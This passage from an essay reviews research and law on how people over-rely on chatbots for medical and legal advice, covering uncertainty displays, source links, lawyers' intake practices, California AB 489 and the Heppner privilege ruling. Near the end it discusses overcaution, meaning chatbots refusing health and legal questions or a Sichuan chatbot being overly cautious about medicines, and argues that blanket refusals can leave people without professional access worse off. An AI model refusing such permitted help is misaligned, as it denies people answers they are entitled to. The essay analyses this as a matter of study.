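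Unlike a general warning, a good question could reduce both kinds of error, recommending too little care and recommending too much. ChatGPT Health seems to need such questions, because it recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. But those figures come from written cases, so they don't show how many of the errors more questions would have prevented.

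*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) is the largest trial of this approach. In Google's health app, 802 US adults had 866 conversations with either an ordinary chatbot or one designed to prepare them for an appointment. The preparation chatbot gathered background, explained what to expect, and produced a summary and a prioritised list of questions for the clinician. The researchers, who work at Google, found that patients benefited more from the preparation chatbot and that all the chatbots were medically safe. They left the effects on the appointment and on patients' health to later studies.

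Sayres and colleagues also measured what people thought of the conversation, not what they decided. People may not want to answer questions before they get any help, so the design showed the best answer so far in a side column and kept the questions in the main one. Asking people for facts is promising, but these trials don't show that it reduces overreliance.

### Showing how uncertain the answer is

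Other designs try to change how people judge the answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 US graduates without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions and a chatbot's answers, four of which were wrong. Participants could consult better sources by opening the chatbot's links or searching the web. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on the words with the highest model uncertainty.

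| Uncertainty display | Followed wrong answers | Rejected right answers | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.7% | 17.3% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 55.1% | 23.4% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 51.9% | 18.0% | 64.6% |
| Individual words | 57.3% | 11.4% | 64.8% |

No display significantly improved accuracy. Highlighting words made people agree with the chatbot more often overall, in 73.0% of cases compared with 67.4%. Scores for each step made people check less. They opened links in 32% of cases, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web in 25%, compared with 34%. The detailed scores may have made the answer look already checked.

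Part of the problem is that the scores measure how sure the model is about which word to choose, so they can be low when its facts are right and high when they are wrong. These answers came from GPT-4o mini, and a newer model might estimate its own errors better. But developers would still need to test the display on people, because a more accurate score could also discourage them from checking the answers.

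General warnings are easier to add. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested ways of explaining the risks of health chatbots, but it measured trust and confidence, not whether people relied on the right answers. Participants read scripted conversations and saw the risk message only once, so its effect could fade with repetition.

### Sources that people can open

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found better results for links to sources. They gave 308 people a fictional chatbot's answers to factual questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Each answer came with or without an explanation, and with or without links.

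| What came with the answer | Followed wrong answers | Rejected right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 78.2% | 32.8% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 26.6% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% |

Sources alone reduced both errors. Explanations made people follow the chatbot more whether it was right or wrong, which is a concern because chatbots explain almost everything. Adding sources to an answer that already had an explanation reduced the first error by 5.9 percentage points and the second by 1.7.

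It doesn't follow that chatbots should stop explaining. Compared with sources alone, sources with an explanation raised accuracy by 6.5 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 8.7 when it was wrong. If the chatbot is right a share p of the time, the two designs do equally well when:

6.5p = 8.7(1 − p), so p = 57%

Explanations prevent more errors than they cause when the chatbot is right more than 57% of the time. If following a wrong answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, that threshold rises to 80%. These figures come from quiz questions. The best design depends on the chatbot's accuracy and the stakes.

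Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Some of that gap may exist because careful people click more. The sources were real and mostly relevant, so poor links might help less.

Participants also did better when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did, and participants who saw one of these were right 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for those who saw a consistent explanation. A non-expert can notice a contradiction without knowing the field, so Kim, Vaughan and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions, though they did not test this.

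### Deciding before seeing the answer

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the chatbot's may make them think harder about why it disagrees. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier research in which methods like this, known as cognitive forcing, reduced overreliance in one-off decisions more dependably than explanations did. But three of these methods failed in an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They helped least with participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need help most.

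In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered difficult reasoning questions from the US law school admission test, then saw GPT-4o's advice and answered again. Half of the advice was wrong. Some participants saw plain advice. Others saw advice with a reminder to verify it, advice with uncertain words highlighted, or an argument that implied the answer without stating it. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

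| Form of the advice | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| With a reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| With the answer only implied | 37% | 42% |

Everyone answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show how much deciding first helps. It does show that people who decide first still often switch to wrong advice. Highlighting and implied answers made them switch less, but also seemed to make them reject more good advice, though that increase could be due to chance. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between accepting wrong advice and rejecting good advice, and it did not significantly improve that balance when the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar. Disclaimers had no consistent effect in Denecke and Gabarron's study of medical answers.

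The 56% also overstates the harm, because it includes people who swapped one wrong answer for another. Only 36% of first answers were right, so many participants had no correct answer to keep. A patient guessing at a diagnosis is in a similar position. One suggestion is that someone who already has a doctor's advice could write down what the doctor recommended and why before opening the chatbot, so that they have a better answer to compare with the chatbot's.

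### What professionals can do

Some law firms now ask clients about their chatbot use at the first meeting. Robert (2026), in *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work*, describes an Ohio firm whose clients have shared financial records with chatbots and sometimes expect an outcome that contradicts the firm's legal advice. Its lawyers ask new clients whether and how they use AI. An employment firm in Ontario also asks at intake, after seeing clients who wanted to bring legally invalid claims based on a chatbot's advice. Both firms now cover AI use in their client agreements. Robert doesn't report whether these steps have changed what clients do.

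Asking clients early what a chatbot has told them lets the professional correct a mistaken expectation before they act on it. *Your client has already asked AI. Use it* (Cooke, 2026) describes an imagined business owner who brings 11 pages of chatbot analysis about a former employee's unfair dismissal claim and is wrong on two of the three points that matter. Cooke advises lawyers to read such pages because they show what the client hopes and fears. This could take a lot of time, since 40% to 50% of applicants in unfair dismissal and similar cases use AI to prepare their claims, according to preliminary research by Australia's workplace tribunal.

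An easier approach would be to ask clients for the messages they typed. These are usually much shorter than the replies and show which facts the client never gave the chatbot. Doctors could do the same, or ask for a short summary like the one Tan and colleagues' chatbot produces. They would probably learn more if they routinely asked every patient, since some hide their chatbot use for fear of being judged.

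#### Agreeing who pays for checking

A client agreement can also set a price for checking. The lawyer could answer the client's question at the usual rate, examine the one chatbot argument the client finds most convincing, and read the rest only if the client agrees to pay for it. In the supply contract example, this would cut the cost of checking from $2,400 to $240. The owner would then have a reason to choose her best argument instead of sending all ten.

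The price could also discourage clients, especially those with little money, from raising good arguments. A firm could reduce this risk by including one check in its ordinary fee. Without an experiment, it is hard to know whether clients would send better questions or just stop mentioning the chatbot.

#### Using facts the client can check

When a lawyer and a chatbot disagree, the lawyer can point to a fact that the client can check without trusting the lawyer. The accident victim who was offered $25,000 may doubt the lawyer's explanation of settlement strategy, but can read the page of the insurance policy that limits payment to $25,000.

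Such a fact can greatly change what a suspicious client should believe. In the earlier example, a client who thought the lawyer might reject anything from a chatbot still had reason to give its argument a 35% chance after the lawyer rejected it. Suppose that lawyers can produce a decisive document in 90% of cases where the argument is bad, but only 10% of cases where it is good. Seeing the document should then lower the chance to:

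(0.35 × 0.10) / (0.35 × 0.10 + 0.65 × 0.90) = 6%

The evidence for this approach is indirect. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations of an AI's advice reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem. A lawyer's explanation may work the same way, but those experiments didn't test professionals. Some disagreements also depend on experience, such as knowing how a local judge tends to rule, and the client can't verify that from a document.

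### Recording a reason before overruling a specialist

A company could require managers to explain in writing, before they act, why they are rejecting a specialist's advice. The record would state the advice, the manager's response, any chatbot material the manager used, and who has authority to decide. The manager would have to address the specialist's objection, and others could step in while the decision could still be reversed.

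The humanities grants show how such a rule can fail. The officials had a written "DEI Rationale" for each grant, but many were a few words from ChatGPT. A chatbot can produce a reason for almost any decision, so decision-makers have to answer the specialist's specific point in the record. At the endowment, officials would have had to use the application itself to explain why a grant that the staff had rated "not applicable" was about DEI.

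The timing of safeguards also matters. The law firm Zuckerman Spaeder reads the Krafton judgment as showing that the company brought in its legal team late, to document a strategy it had already chosen. Krafton's internal messages and the surviving ChatGPT material helped the court conclude that the official reasons for the dismissals were a pretext. These records helped the studio's leaders afterwards but did not prevent the takeover. A rule requiring Krafton's board to see Maria Park's warning first might have worked better.

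These cases don't show that recorded reasons improve decisions. Managers who expect a lawsuit may avoid writing anything down, and an honest manager may give in to a mistaken specialist to avoid the paperwork. To test the rule, a large organisation could introduce it in randomly chosen departments and have outside experts judge the disputed decisions. It should count both the good and the bad advice that managers accepted because of the rule.

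### What current rules restrict

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which the governor approved on October 11, 2025, extends existing rules on professional titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. It also bans any "term, letter, or phrase" in advertising or a chatbot's responses that implies an AI's health advice comes from a licensed human. Each use is a separate violation, and the profession's licensing board can seek a court order to stop it.

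In Sun and colleagues' survey, a professional's label raised trust, so a false label could plausibly cause overreliance. But AB 489 doesn't stop a chatbot from giving medical advice, and it changes little for people who already know they are talking to ChatGPT. Chen and colleagues describe the law as also covering design elements, but its text mentions only terms, letters and phrases, so it is unclear whether a picture of a doctor in a white coat would violate the law.

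OpenAI's *Usage Policies* prohibit using its services to give people "tailored advice that requires a license" unless someone who holds that licence takes a suitable part in it. Law and medicine are the policy's two examples. The rule is usually dated to October 2025. It clearly covers a business that sells ChatGPT's legal advice to customers. It is less clear whether it covers someone who asks about their own lease, since that person isn't providing advice to anyone.

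OpenAI's rule restricts users, not what the model writes. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a note from a US law firm, explains that people can still ask for legal and medical advice and that the change is mainly meant to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such terms as shifting responsibility to users. The terms may help OpenAI in court, as in its dispute with Nippon Life, but few people will rely on ChatGPT less because of a policy they haven't read.

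Developers could make chatbots more cautious, but in Sichuan a chatbot that was cautious about medicines seems to have led to more tests as well as fewer prescriptions.

### Chatbot conversations as evidence

Clients' conversations with chatbots can also become evidence against them, as in *United States v. Heppner* (2026), which Rakoff decided. Bradley Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to outline his possible defence after learning that he was under investigation. The ruling concerned roughly 31 documents recording these conversations, which federal agents seized when they arrested him.

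Attorney-client privilege, which protects what clients tell their lawyers, did not cover the conversations, partly because Claude is not a lawyer, its privacy policy allowed disclosure, and Heppner had consulted it on his own initiative. The last reason also ruled out the separate protection for material that lawyers, or people working at their direction, prepare for a case.

Heppner later shared the material with his lawyers, but this did not make it privileged. Rakoff added that Heppner gave up any protection for information from his lawyers when he typed it into Claude. A client who pastes a lawyer's email into a chatbot for a second opinion could therefore lose the protection for that email.

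The ruling leaves one possible way around this, since Rakoff wrote that Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had told Heppner to use it. He didn't have to decide that question, so lawyers can't safely rely on it. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) still suggests that companies have lawyers oversee any use of AI in legal matters, and warns that the ruling's reasoning also applies to some chatbots sold to businesses. Courts haven't settled the wider question, since judges in Michigan and Colorado have protected material that people representing themselves created with chatbots.

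Fear that chatbot conversations could be disclosed could reduce overreliance by discouraging some clients from asking a chatbot about disagreements with their lawyer. But it would discourage useful second opinions just as much, because the ruling depends on who the client talked to and on what terms, not on whether the advice was good. The ruling also can't deter people who have never heard of it, which gives lawyers another reason to raise the subject at the first meeting.

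### People with no professional to ask

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call the Heppner ruling flawed in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* and argue that it threatens the access to legal services that AI can provide. On their reading, even a defendant who used an AI translator could lose the privilege. People who can afford only an hour of a lawyer's time have the most to gain from preparing with a chatbot, but doing so could now help their opponent.

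The objection is stronger against rules that would make chatbots refuse to answer. Suppose a chatbot is right 75% of the time, a professional 85%, and a person with neither 50%. If everyone currently follows the chatbot, and a share x of them would see a professional after a refusal, refusing improves the average only if:

0.85x + 0.50(1 − x) > 0.75, so x > 71%

If only 40% would see a professional, the share of right decisions would fall from 75% to 64%. These numbers are invented, and all errors are counted as equally harmful. A refusal is easier to justify when a wrong answer could kill someone and emergency care is available than when the person would miss a court deadline without an answer.

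Restrictions may also affect people unequally. In Sichuan, the chatbot's effects did not spread to patients without access, so Chen and colleagues conclude that unequal access to AI could lead directly to unequal benefits. If rules led free chatbots to stop giving health and legal advice, people who could pay for a professional would lose much less than those who couldn't.

A chatbot could reduce this conflict by asking whether a doctor or lawyer has already advised the user. If so, it could ask what reason the professional gave and suggest questions to take back to them. If not, it could answer as well as it can and say where to find free help. A trial of this design would need to include both groups, since an improvement for people who have a professional could hide a loss for people who don't.
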